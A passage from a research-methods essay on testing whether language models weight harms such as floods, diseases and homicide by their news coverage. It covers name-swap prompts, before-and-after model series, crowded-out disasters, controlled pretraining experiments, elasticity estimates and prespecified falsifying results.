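A more direct test keeps the harm the same and changes only the country's name. The evaluator could describe a flood that kills 40 people and leaves 5,000 homeless, set it first in one country and then in another, and ask the model each time how much relief to send. Because the floods are identical, any difference in the answers must come from what the model associates with the names.

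A model associates a country's name with the country's wealth and how people regard its government, as well as with its news coverage. The evaluator should therefore use many pairs of countries that are similar in wealth, population and politics but differ in coverage. An invented country would also be a useful comparison because the model has read nothing about it.

Both versions should also mention the name equally often, because repetition within a prompt could mimic or hide any effect of repetition in training text. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested whether models in simulated social media give higher ratings to content they have already seen. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated content about one point truer and raised its importance ratings by even more. Llama-3.1-8B rated it very slightly truer but lower in other respects, while GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change.

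### Comparing models from before and after a spike in coverage

If coverage of a harm suddenly rises while its death toll stays the same, models trained before and after the rise should weight it differently. Commercial models are hard to compare this way because developers usually change the size, training methods and post-training between versions.

Researchers have built series of models that differ mainly in the date of their text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish models, describes several. TiMaGPT consists of twelve small English models, each trained from scratch on text from before a different cutoff year between 2011 and 2022. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. According to *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), each version after the first starts from the previous year's model and continues training on the new year's text.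 *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added training on instructions, which makes the models easier to question. The 2014 version correctly completed all three test sentences about events before its cutoff and none of the three about later events.

The evaluator should compare the harm whose coverage spiked with similar harms whose coverage did not, since weightings may change between years for other reasons. Suppose a model's weighting of one harm rises from 1.2 to 1.8 after its coverage triples, while its weighting of a comparison harm with steady coverage rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The first weighting grew by a factor of 1.5 and the second by a factor of 1.2, so the spike accounts for a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. The elasticity of the weighting with respect to coverage is ln 1.25 / ln 3, or about 0.2.

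A spike usually changes the tone of coverage as well as its volume, so this design can't separate the two. The models are also small and may not make meaningful trade-offs. For larger models with a single stated cutoff, that date can be misleading. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compared stated cutoffs with dates inferred from models' behaviour. OLMo-7B's training text ended in early 2023, but the inferred date was early 2020 when based on perplexity and 2022 when based on the verb tenses the model used with different years. A model's training data could therefore contain very little text from a spike shortly before its official cutoff.

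### Using disasters that other news crowded out

Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympics and other big news to find disasters that got less coverage for reasons unrelated to need. An evaluator could use the same disasters to test a model. The prompt would give each disaster's name, date, type, death toll and number of people affected, and ask how much relief it deserved. If coverage affects the model's weightings, the model should assign less relief to the disasters that other news crowded out.

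To estimate the elasticity, the evaluator divides the difference in log weighting by the difference in log coverage. If the crowded-out disasters had 30% less coverage and received 3% less weight, the elasticity would be ln 0.97 / ln 0.7, or about 0.09. The evaluator would need hundreds or thousands of disasters to detect a difference this small. Eisensee and Strömberg's data end in 2002, but Fetzer and Garg's articles begin in 2016 and would allow a test on more recent events.

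The evaluator would have to check that other news reduced the amount of text about a disaster in the training collection, and not just its television coverage at the time, because encyclopedias and aid agencies may have described the disaster later. Coverage also affected which disasters received American relief, so a model might give more to a well-covered disaster because its training text describes a large relief effort. That would still be an effect of coverage, though an indirect one.

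### Changing frequency while keeping the stance fixed

Continued pretraining is the strongest test because the evaluator controls the text. Waight and colleagues' comparison of scripted and unscripted news, matched by topic and date, is a good model for building the document sets, except that this test has to vary the number of documents instead of their content.

An evaluator could test the effect of frequency by inventing two diseases and writing 1,000 different reports that leave the disease's name blank. The evaluator randomly assigns 900 reports to one disease and 100 to the other, with 80% of each group calling for action. One copy of the model trains on these reports, and a second copy trains on the same reports with the names swapped. Both diseases have the same symptoms, death rate and tone of coverage, and neither copy has read anything else about them. If each copy gives more weight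 to whichever disease had 900 reports, the frequency of coverage must be the cause.

The reports should differ from one another, since a model might memorise 900 copies of a single report. Some copies of the model should also train with the frequencies equal and the share of calls for action changed from 80% to 50%, to show whether the test can detect any effect of text on weightings. Training on several amounts of text, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 reports, would show whether the effect keeps growing. The website *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* plots the results of Waight and colleagues' experiment in this way.

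An experiment with invented diseases can show that frequency can change a weighting, but not that it has done so for homicide. A model already knows a lot about homicide, so another 900 reports might make no difference. The evaluator could repeat the experiment by adding or removing real documents, and *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a general method for doing this. As in Waight and colleagues' experiment, the added text would come last in training, which could exaggerate its effect.

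### Problems that affect every design

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's answer. "Murder" and "killing" express disapproval, while "cardiovascular event" does not, so the evaluator should word each question in several ways and treat the variation in the answers as part of the uncertainty.

An evaluator needs to ask every question with the options in both orders, because in Trhlik and colleagues' comparisons of countries, only about 80% of choices stayed the same when the options were swapped.

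A model might refuse to choose between victims of violence but readily compare diseases. Leaving out refusals would then remove the harms that matter most to the test. Röttger and colleagues found refusals in 12% of the answers they labelled by hand, although with neutral wording, models answered more often than they refused on almost every issue. The evaluator can calculate the elasticity twice, counting every refusal first as a choice for the more heavily covered harm and then as a choice against it. If the two results point in opposite directions, the test is inconclusive.

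Of the five contexts that Trhlik and colleagues tested, a bare question produced the second most unusual rankings, after a Reddit post, so it isn't a neutral setting. A test for the health department should use funding memos and budget requests like the ones its staff would write.

A model's answers about hypothetical lives may not match what it does in a task. The evaluator could give it realistic grant applications to score, or a limited number of follow-up calls to assign, without mentioning moral trade-offs. The health department should worry more about an elasticity that appears in these tasks than about one that appears only in hypothetical choices.

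Post-training can remove a skew or add one, so the evaluator should test both the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model if the developer has published them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) gives a reason to look for frequency effects at this stage too. It examined how ten reward models scored single words as answers to a question, adjusting for how positive each word was. Common words got significantly higher scores in five of the models when the question asked for the greatest thing, and in eight when it asked for the worst. A reward model with this bias could score a common word such as "murder" above a rarer one as the worst thing, even if both harms were equally bad.

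### Results that would count against the hypothesis

An evaluator should decide before running a test which results would count against an effect of coverage:

| Design | Result that would count against the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Regression across many harms | The elasticity is close to zero, with a narrow range of uncertainty, or falls to zero after adjustment for the panel's weightings |
| Swapped names | Weightings follow wealth or need, and barely differ between countries that are alike except in coverage |
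| Models before and after a spike | The harm's weighting rises no more than those of the comparison harms, or rises before the spike |
| Crowded-out disasters | These disasters get the same weight as others, although the training text says much less about them |
| Frequency experiment | Nine times as many reports make no difference, but changing the share that call for action does |

The result of the frequency experiment would be evidence only against an effect of the amount of coverage. News could still distort a model's weightings through its tone or its choice of cases. The evaluator can look for this by adding to the regression a measure of how often the text on each harm calls for action. If the elasticity then disappears, the model is probably responding to what people write about a harm rather than how often they write about it.

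To reject the hypothesis, an evaluator needs an estimate precise enough to rule out any effect that would matter. Finding no effect is not enough, because a small or careless study will often miss one that exists. For example, if a study ruled out any elasticity above 0.03, the 445-fold difference between homicide and heart disease could change their relative weighting by at most about 20%.

The effects of crime reporting and campaign writing could cancel out, so the evaluator should also estimate the elasticity separately for harms that appear mostly in the news and those that appear mostly in campaign writing.
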